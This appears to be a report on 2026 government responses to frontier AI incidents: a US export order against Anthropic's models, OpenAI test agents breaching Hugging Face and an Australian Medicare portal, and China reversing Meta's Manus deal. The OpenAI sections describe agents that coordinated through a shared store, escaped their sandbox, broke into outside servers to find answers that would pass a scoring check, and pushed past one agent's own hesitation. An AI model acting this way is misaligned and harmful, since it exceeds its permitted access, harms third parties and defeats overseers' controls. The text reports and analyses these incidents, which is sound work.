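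Under the export rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and the term also covers companies incorporated abroad. A French engineer on a work visa in Chicago therefore now needed a license to use Fable 5, and so did an American on a business trip to Paris, because Paris is a foreign destination. Under the letter, only citizens and permanent residents inside the United States could lawfully use the models without a license.

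Anthropic could not sort its users by citizenship, because an internet address shows only a rough location and a payment card shows only a billing country. Business accounts are harder still, since one customer may give thousands of employees access to the model or build it into a product for its own clients. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night and kept its older models online.

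The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein pointed out that this could lock out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

The shutdown came at a bad time for Anthropic, which had filed confidentially a few weeks earlier to sell shares to the public at a valuation of more than $900 billion. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out, which made it easier to suspect a grudge. But Anthropic was not the only developer under pressure. Within two weeks the government had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, though only Anthropic faced a published threat of prosecution.

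### The talks and the two later letters

On Monday, June 15, Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department. Fall, who still ran CAISI, led technical meetings, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the pressure on the Commerce Department to reopen access came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The administration had its own reason to settle because, as Rozenshtein observed, a long ban on a leading model could weaken confidence in the whole American AI industry.

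On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress wrote to Lutnick in a letter published by the Office of Representative Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked which tests the order was based on, whether other models had the same ability, whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and what would get the order lifted. They requested an answer by June 26.

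On that day Lutnick partly relented. His second letter, which Axios described in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organizations on an attached list and to their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign staff could also use it again. Fable 5 stayed under export controls. The more dangerous version came back first because the government could name every organization that would have it. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the license requirements if circumstances changed.

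OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. On June 2, officials had created a voluntary system on paper, and by the end of the month they were helping to choose the first users of Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models.

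Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30. He wrote on X that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that runs export controls, had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models and that Anthropic no longer needed a license for either, as Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Officials kept a say in who could use Mythos 5, because Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, would get it.

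### What Anthropic agreed to

In his June 26 letter, Lutnick recorded a promise by Anthropic to cooperate with officials on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. He did not elaborate. Anthropic's own list, published on June 30, is more specific:

- It will give government partners earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, together with their safeguards. Anthropic staff will work alongside the government's testers before a broad release.
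- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks, tell the government about them, and share the new safeguards for testing. Officials will see its reports on malicious users before the public does.
- It will set up teams to work on the government's research priorities and provide a "significant" amount of computing.
- It will help to write a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

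Anthropic described these as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. The list sets no length for the testing period and gives the government no veto over a release. Anthropic conceded less than the Pentagon had demanded, since nothing on the list required it to permit a use it opposed. It must still pay for the computing and staff time, and it will find it hard to go back on promises made after an order like this one.

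Anthropic also trained a new classifier to block the behavior in Amazon's report, and says it works in more than 99% of cases. As a result, Fable 5 refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when the government ordered the models withdrawn. CAISI's publications have been halted, so only Anthropic's account of the researchers' view is available.

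Anthropic's tests also raise doubts about how much danger there was. The company gave the task from Amazon's report to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could write the same attack demonstration. Anthropic obviously wanted that result, but a group of security experts made a similar point in an open letter, as keepingpacenews noted in *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*. The experts also warned that the ban weakened American defenders while doing little to hinder attackers.

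An official could fairly answer that one gap in a safeguard often leads to others, and that it is too late to act after someone has used one in an attack. The two sides had no agreed way to measure how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since begun drafting one. It would score a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right.

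### The "is informed" letter

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), successor to the bureau that once licensed encryption, applies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS normally controls an item by publishing a rule that adds it to a public list. It can also act without publishing a rule, by sending a company a private "is informed" letter. From then on, that company needs a license for the exports the letter describes. BIS had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

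The letter is also quicker for the government to issue. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review applications for export licenses. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that a letter imposing a license requirement doesn't need those departments' approval, and that the June 12 letter had not gone through an interagency review (S&P Global, 2026).

Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. The first, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, allows BIS to send a letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the 2018 act, authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

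To justify an immediate ban on every foreigner in the world, the government needed the speed of Section 744.22 and the breadth of Section 4817. Section 744.22 gives BIS a fast procedure but covers spies and soldiers in named countries. Section 4817 covers a far wider range of technology, but the four members of Congress pointed out that it has a process of public notice and interagency consultation, and asked whether the department had followed it.

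### Does answering a prompt release technology?

Export law can apply even when nothing crosses a border. If an American firm shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer in San Francisco, the law treats that as an export to India, which lawyers call a deemed export. The regulations define a deemed export as a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, so the government had to show that Anthropic releases technology or source code when Fable 5 answers a question.

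Rozenshtein separates three things that officials might have meant to control: the weights, the answers, and access to the running model.

The weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself. But they stay on the servers Anthropic uses and never reach customers, so a rule about weights would affect foreign employees who handle them and hardly anyone else.

A model's answers do reach the customer. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Detailed instructions for a cyberattack might qualify, but an ordinary answer about tax law would not. A ban on every answer would therefore make sense only if Fable 5's safeguards could not block the dangerous ones, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could. Lutnick's letter named the two models but didn't refer to particular answers or say which controlled items they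 would help to build.

The government's position is weakest on access, which is what the letter restricted. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 BIS rule, under which briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release and "theoretical or potential access" is not one. Somebody using Fable 5 sends text over the internet and gets text back, without seeing the model's weights, design or source code. BIS had also told companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on somebody else's server is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June. In January, the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export law to remote use, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

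Anthropic's best argument is that letting people use Fable 5 gives them no technology. That argument conflicts with another possible defense, the regulations' exemption for software that its owner has already distributed widely. Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people, but to use the exemption, Anthropic would have to argue that letting them use the model counts as distributing it.

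### The government's best arguments

The government's best answer about access is distillation, in which a rival sends a model a massive number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. The copy is imperfect, but it can acquire much of the original's skill without anybody stealing the weights. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, extract abilities from Claude this way. If so, officials could argue that access to a model is enough to transfer the technology.

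Harvard Law Review responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering. The deemed-export rules exclude machine-readable object code, even though a patient engineer can work backward from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, a model's answer should not count as a release just because it can be used for distillation. This is a sound reading of the rules, but it may understate the practical danger, because companies now routinely copy models by questioning them. A more serious problem with the distillation argument is that it would justify controls on every good American model. The order left Anthropic's other models available to foreigners, and DeepSeek could question those too.

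The argument from cyber risk is better. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using its full cyber abilities. Anthropic says the model is better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the best human experts. Mayer Brown, which doubts the order's legal basis, accepts that the fear of foreign military intelligence had a factual basis. Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that a frontier model has both civilian and military uses and is just the sort of technology that export controls exist to govern.

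The ban's breadth can also be defended, because a Chinese intelligence officer could have evaded a ban limited to users in China and Russia by going through a company in a third country. But he could also have used an American citizen's account, which the order would have left open if Anthropic had been able to tell its American users from its foreign ones. Section 744.22 requires a risk involving particular users in particular countries, and Lutnick wrote nothing to explain why a Canadian programmer or a Japanese bank posed one. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using that provision to demand licenses for every foreigner.

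The other argument for the order is speed, since a serious jailbreak can spread online in an afternoon and a public rule can take months. A quick and crude order was defensible for the first few days, while officials and engineers worked out what Amazon had found. It became harder to defend as days passed and Lutnick published no standard for lifting it. BIS could later have put models with certain measurable abilities in a temporary category on its control list, as Mayer Brown suggested, so that other developers would know which models the controls covered.

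At the July hearing, Democrats complained that major policies were being made through private letters. Kessler denied that the order had come from a phone call, but would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, as the Wall Street Journal had reported. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. When Representative Ami Bera asked what would make the next developer cooperate voluntarily, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models." Under the June 2 order, a developer may still decline to show the government a model, but it now has to consider that officials may respond with an export letter.

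Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days earlier that officials should be able to stop a dangerous release, but under a law that provided for outside testing and protection against favoritism, neither of which was in the letter.

### A customer's lawsuit

Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on June 23, asking the federal district court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion, an American company whose software drafts and manages legal cases, was building Fable 5 into its products and employed programmers in Canada.

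Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and that no existing export classification covered a model in the cloud. It also pointed out that Congress had barred the president from using emergency economic powers to restrict trade in "informational materials" such as books and films. This second argument resembles cryptographers' earlier argument that code is speech, but it rests on a statute, and Lutnick had not cited the emergency law.

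Anthropic itself switched the model off, so a customer in Legion's position first has to show that the government caused its loss. Legion's complaint, quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, anticipated this objection by saying that Anthropic "complied with the government's command under threat of enforcement consequences."

The court never decided these questions. Legion dropped the case after the models returned, according to its lawyers at Spencer Fane, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. That was sensible for Legion, which had what it wanted, but other developers still don't know whether a court would accept the government's reading of "export". An order that lasts 18 days will usually end before a judge can rule on it, and the department can send another.

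### Reactions abroad

The order applied equally to allies and adversaries. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, but British users lost access to the model along with everyone else. Axios reported that the shutdown weakened allied countries' cyber defenses and left them uncertain about what would follow. American organizations regained access to Mythos 5 first, and Glasswing's foreign partners were still waiting on June 30.

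Many foreign customers had long worried that Washington could switch off the American technology they depended on, and now they had seen it happen. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington research group, argued in a commentary that the "blunt kill switch boomeranged," because a model that the American and British governments had reviewed before its launch went offline within a day of a company's complaint.

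Competitors used the shutdown to promote alternatives. The Japanese lab Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls," according to an analysis in Lawfare. Palantir, an American defense contractor, urged customers around the world to use models whose weights they could download and run themselves. The analysis concluded that the lost trust would be difficult to repair, but it gives no count of customers who left, and both companies had something to sell. Still, Palantir's advice is striking from a firm so close to the US government, and it would have protected a customer in this case because Lutnick could not have switched off a copy running on the customer's own server abroad.

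### The chip rule of November 2026

BIS did issue a rule on remote access five months later, but it covered chips. BIS announced the rule on November 15 (BIS, 2026) and put it into force on November 19. It targets Chinese companies that cannot buy advanced American chips and instead rent them in other countries' data centers. A supplier now needs a license to send such chips to a data center anywhere if it knows the center provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the center's operator may also need permission if it later takes on such a customer.

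The rule departs from BIS's earlier advice that renting out computing power is not an export. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to restrict remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The act was still a proposal in November. A court that accepted the chip rule might therefore be more receptive to the theory behind the Fable letter, although the rule at least applies to physical chips that someone has shipped.

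It also differs from the letter in ways Anthropic's supporters had asked for. It is public, sets a numerical threshold, names the countries concerned and invites comments until January 19, 2027. But it includes a new power to send "is informed" letters about data centers. *Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026) notes that it also formally cancels a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had already declined to enforce, which would have put the weights of the most advanced models on the control list. That entry was the closest thing the export rules had to a published standard for AI models.

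## OpenAI after its agents broke into outside systems, 2026

The June export order was based on a fear that foreign spies might misuse Anthropic's models. That same summer, OpenAI's agents got into outside systems, though no spies were involved and nobody at OpenAI had told them to. In June one agent reached non-public files on an Australian government website, and in July hundreds more broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Officials in Australia and the United States responded with subpoenas, letters and reviews, but no agency is known to have ordered OpenAI to withdraw a model.

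### How a test became a break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use flaws in software. It wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off many of their safeguards and relied on a sealed computing environment to contain them. Two models took part in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The research model did most of the damage.

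Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves came from those 198. The agents were supposed to work alone, but they turned a shared software store into a message board, found a way onto the internet, and searched for the answers. They guessed that Hugging Face might have them. Between July 11 and 13 they ran their own code on dozens of its servers and copied four private code repositories.

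Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from the research group Redwood spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records, and published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and about 700 joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, adds in the *Brief independent investigation* that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every task. They spent the following days trying to make the scoring program accept it. OpenAI's scoring program never checked how a model had found its answer, so the extra days gained them nothing.

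Some agents noticed they were out of bounds. One reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized." Another paused after deciding it should not harm real infrastructure. A fellow agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

METR's outside review was limited because OpenAI chose the period that counted as the incident, July 7 to 13, which left out the earlier warnings and the Australian breach. METR wrote that, except where its report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the review's conclusions.

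### The warnings OpenAI missed

In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue. The agents' activity crashed the software store on July 4, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. The leaders handling the July alarm did not know about the message board. Responders cleaned up and let the cyber tests resume on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI disclosed these failures, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes them.

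Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. On July 16 it announced the attack without knowing who was behind it and said it had told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until July 20, after an alarm about its internal systems. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on July 21. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites Reuters' sources as saying that the FBI had heard about the attack before OpenAI noticed it.

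### The Medicare portal

In June OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent went to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's Medicare health insurance. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent got around the blocks, read non-public files and left a small test file on the server. The information it took included aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patients' records.

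OpenAI found the breach in August, during the review that followed the Hugging Face incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails tabled in parliament to trace what happened next. On September 10, OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Nobody there read the email until the following afternoon, more than a day later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI was slow to report the breach and chose a poor address, but the agency also contributed to the delay.

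| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal (Australian dates) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents got in | July 11–13 | June 19 |
| OpenAI learned of it | July 20 | By August 12 |
| Officials learned of it | By July 16, from Hugging Face | September 10–11, from OpenAI |
| The public learned of it | July 16, and of OpenAI's role on July 21 | September 24, from the government |

Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the email arrived, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. By then OpenAI's security team had known about the breach for about three weeks.

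In late September OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer, the Associated Press reported. It is less clear when OpenAI discovered this or told the agencies concerned.

### What OpenAI stopped, delayed and restricted

OpenAI shut down the test and, by July 23, had stopped all work with the research model's family. On July 25 it stopped training the model that had led the attack. OpenAI had accurately told the public that no model planned for upcoming release had helped exploit Hugging Face, but it later disclosed that a relative of GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship, had taken over part of the company's own research network on July 19.

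On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy. In this stage of training, a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28. On September 1, the company rated Astra as Critical for cyber risk, the first of its models to reach that level, and two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers. The public version is meant to refuse advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI limited the model's full abilities to a small group of testers.

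The new controls failed within weeks. On September 20 an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. Days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted scope in internal tests. These decisions delayed OpenAI's work and presumably cost it money, but development continued, and AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by December 1. OpenAI itself decided when each pause ended.

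### Subpoenas and letters in the United States

Before OpenAI had finished its own review, Alabama attorney general Steve Marshall and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to Altman, telling him to preserve records and immediately halt the company's internal cyber evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. The demand to halt evaluations could have backfired, because without such tests OpenAI would not have known how dangerous Astra was and would have had less reason to restrict it. A demand to suspend tests until OpenAI had repaired the test environment would have been easier to defend.

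Marshall also subpoenaed OpenAI over whether it had broken Alabama's consumer-protection law. The law is an awkward fit because the harm came from an internal experiment and the victim was another business. California's attorney general announced a subpoena on October 1 (Grande, 2026, *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*). Delaware then opened an investigation (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). Its Department of Justice had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure a year earlier.

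Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry on September 9. Clough (2026) reported in *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* that members of a Senate homeland-security subcommittee sent Altman letters that day asking about the breach. An official confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, was also investigating several labs, including Anthropic. Axios reported that the FTC investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the break-in cannot have prompted it.

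### The White House accord and Clayton's office

On September 29 President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on what the White House now calls "super intelligence." The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it has no legal force. A company that broke it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the government's goodwill.

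Five days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. It will gather views from AI companies, infrastructure operators and religious groups, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to make recommendations, so they are due around the start of February 2027. Under a reported charter, it will consider whether labs should be legally required to tell the government about breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. At its first meeting it set up committees on incident reporting, infrastructure, and law enforcement and accountability, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*.

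Clayton rejected the excuse that an agent had acted on its own. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI systems that hack websites (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). His office can recommend rules that would make developers legally responsible. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the office had no lasting strategy backed by Congress, which is a fair criticism because its main product will be a report.

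The Force includes two people who were involved in the Anthropic dispute, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against the company. Michael is one of the Force's three vice chairs. Another is Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, which is investigating some of the companies the Force will consult.

### Australia finds no crime and plans a new law

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the Medicare breach in New York, where he was attending the UN General Assembly. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government and that there would "obviously be legal consequences," according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But Marles called the impact relatively minor and said officials were still working out whether OpenAI had broken any law. OpenAI apologized for the breach and its slow response.

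No legal consequences followed. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry into AI that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. This did not settle whether a crime had occurred, and accounts published in November disagree. One states that the agent broke no current law, and another that the question was unsettled. Hacking offenses generally depend on what a person knew or intended, and no person had chosen this target.

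The government decided to change the law instead. On November 10 it accepted 18 recommendations from a review by its own agencies and proposed a dedicated regulator for AI safety. According to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, the regulator would enforce rules requiring frontier developers operating in Australia to manage serious risks, keep their models secure during development, allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the review also suggested a crime of failing to prevent harm, which would cover a company whose model does damage that the company took no reasonable steps to prevent.

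An offense of that kind would shift the question from whether anyone intended the attack to how well the developer had guarded against it. The decision on June 27 to let the test continue would then matter a great deal. But a company that feared prosecution might search less thoroughly for old breaches, and OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion only because it went back through its records. The government seems to have recognized this problem, since companies that report promptly are expected to get some protection from penalties. None of this was law by December. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review created no reporting duty and set no start date, and the government expects to legislate in 2027.

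### Why Anthropic got orders and OpenAI got questions

The companies' openness explains little of the difference in how governments treated them. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for four weeks before it emailed a public inbox, and the Australian police still opened no case. In the United States, OpenAI admitted its role within a day of discovering it, but Hugging Face had already told law enforcement. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic over two contract limits that the company had stated openly.

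Timing matters more, because an emergency order is useful for stopping something that is still going on. The Commerce Department acted in June, while the public was using Fable 5 and just after a tester had got past its safeguards. By the time OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers, the break-in at Hugging Face had been over for a week, and the model responsible had never been on sale. By September, however, OpenAI was about to release Astra, which it had itself rated Critical, and the company's recent record gave officials good reason to doubt its controls.

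The most likely reason the government left Astra alone is that OpenAI had already restricted it. OpenAI had also agreed in June to a government request to limit the release of GPT-5.6. By David Sacks's account, Anthropic had refused a similar request about Fable 5. Officials have less need to issue an order when a company agrees to their requests. However, no official has said publicly that the government held back because of OpenAI's pauses, and Sacks's account gives only one side. The explanation also applies only to the export order, not to the Pentagon's complaint, which was that Anthropic restricted its model too much.

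The law explains the lack of charges better than the lack of orders. Procurement and export rules apply mainly to products and technology that reach a customer or a foreigner, while OpenAI's agents did their damage during internal work. An export license might have kept foreign engineers from using the research model, but it would not have stopped the model from getting into Hugging Face. Yet the Commerce Department could have sent OpenAI a letter about Astra on the same theory it had used against Fable 5. The Pentagon could have tried applying its broad reading of FASCSA to OpenAI, which also trains its models to refuse some requests.

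Politics is the remaining possible explanation for the companies' different treatment. OpenAI had agreed to supply the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, whereas Judge Lin found that Trump and Hegseth had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Her finding is strong evidence that hostility shaped the Pentagon dispute, but it does not show that anyone protected OpenAI. Hawley, a Republican, and the FTC, led by Trump's chairman, both questioned the company.

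The most telling comparison is with Anthropic, which the administration had twice punished. Between May and August, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. Clayton said the government told the company to help those affected, fix their systems and prevent a repeat, which is roughly how it treated OpenAI. Incomplete forms are much less serious than a break-in, and the administration's relations with Anthropic may have improved by the time he spoke. Still, the administration was probably mild toward OpenAI less out of favoritism than because the problem was an accident that the developer admitted and was already trying to fix.

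## Manus and DeepSeek: Chinese developers under pressure at home and abroad

American officials tried to control who could use Anthropic's models and on what terms, whereas the Chinese government worries more about AI companies' staff and technology leaving the country. In April 2026 it ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a startup that had moved from China to Singapore. DeepSeek stayed in China, where its top researchers reportedly need permission to travel, and foreign governments have banned its app from official devices.

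### From Beijing to Singapore

Manus is an AI agent that can do market research or write software with little supervision. It runs on other companies' models, so its maker is not strictly a frontier developer. Chinese state media nevertheless celebrated Manus as the country's next DeepSeek, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026).

A legal analysis published by Chambers traces Manus's move from China to Singapore. Engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, founded in April 2022, built the early version of the product. A Singapore company was set up around 2023, and the product launched in March 2025. That spring Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, led a $75 million investment and put a partner on the board. In mid-2025 the company moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. By December it had 105 employees across Singapore, Tokyo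 and San Francisco, and annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million.

On December 29, 2025, Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The companies never published a price, but press estimates ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Meta promised that Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would close its operations in China, according to the Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

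### A one-sentence decision

On January 8, 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would check Manus's sale to Meta against the rules on export controls, technology transfer and overseas investment, China Daily reported. Officials also considered whether moving Manus's staff and technology to Singapore had required an export license, according to a Financial Times report cited in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal*.

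The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's top planning agency, announced the decision on April 27. It prohibited foreign investment in the "Manus acquisition project," as Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) translates the term, and ordered the parties to cancel the deal. The announcement gave no reasons and did not name Meta. According to Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026), this was the first publicly confirmed use of China's security review to unwind a cross-border AI deal.

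China's Foreign Investment Law covers investment made in China "directly or indirectly." Under review rules in force since 2021, a foreign buyer must notify the government before taking control of a Chinese business in certain fields, including key technologies. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) explains that a buyer can have control without a majority of the shares, for example through material influence over a company's staffing or technology. A full review has stages of 15, 30 and 60 working days, and officials can extend the last. If they prohibit a deal that has already closed, they can make the parties undo it.

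An American company buying a Singaporean one does not look like investment in China. Chambers suggests that officials got around this by reviewing a "project" instead of a company. The research had begun in Beijing, and the founder, Xiao Hong, still held 28% of the Beijing company in early 2025. Officials could therefore treat the early research, the move and the sale as one transfer. This reconstruction is plausible, but the officials did not explain their reasoning in the decision.

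The law the commission chose also required it to explain less. O'Melveny notes that officials cannot use the rules on exporting technology and data to reverse a change of ownership. Competition law might have allowed a reversal, but the regulator would have needed evidence of harm to competition and would have had to publish a justification.

The government had a serious argument for its authority over the sale, because otherwise any startup could do its research in China, move its headquarters a few months before a sale and avoid review. Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, notes that the American committee that reviews foreign investment also looks past a deal's formal structure. The danger posed by the sale is less clear, since Manus had no large model of its own and the government never identified the technology it wanted to protect. Inc. Russia, citing the Financial Times, reported that officials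 described the purchase as an attempt to put China's technology base under foreign control.

### The founders are called to Beijing

In March, before the decision, the NDRC summoned Xiao and chief scientist Ji Yichao from Singapore. Officials questioned them about possible violations of investment rules and told them they could not leave China, according to three people cited in a Financial Times report that Bloomberg relayed in *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).

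No Chinese agency has confirmed this. A foreign ministry spokesman told reporters he was unaware of the matter, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026), and the commerce ministry later said much the same. The Wall Street Journal reported official advice not to travel, which Chambers distinguishes from a formal exit ban. But Reuters' sources said the founders could not leave, as other news organizations reported. In August the Financial Times reported that Beijing planned to lift the restriction, according to RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026). A person familiar with the matter then told Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* that the restriction had ended and that Xiao had recently traveled between China and Singapore.

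Beijing needed this kind of pressure because it could not cancel a share sale in Singapore by itself. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that former Manus employees kept working at Meta's Singapore office while the founders were in China. Meta also had a financial reason to comply, since advertisers based in China have supplied about a tenth of its revenue.

### Chinese investors buy the company back

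By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to phase out the product, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). Manus's early investors, including Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund, planned to buy it back for $2 billion, according to The Information, as cited in The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). Inc. Russia reported that Benchmark did not plan to take part.

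Tencent, HSG and other investors had already made money from selling Manus to Meta. A person close to the deal told Lianhe Zaobao that they then raised new money to buy the shares back from Meta. Meta's purchase was supposed to end Chinese ownership of Manus, but the sellers still had businesses in China and good reason to help Beijing reverse the deal.

Manus resumed independent operations on September 1, the state-run newspaper Global Times reported in *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*. Some users had to back up and restore their data. On October 8, its parent company announced it had raised more than $500 million at a valuation of $4 billion. Boyu Capital, a Chinese private equity firm, and IDG led the investment. A source told Lianhe Zaobao that Chinese capital now dominates the ownership.

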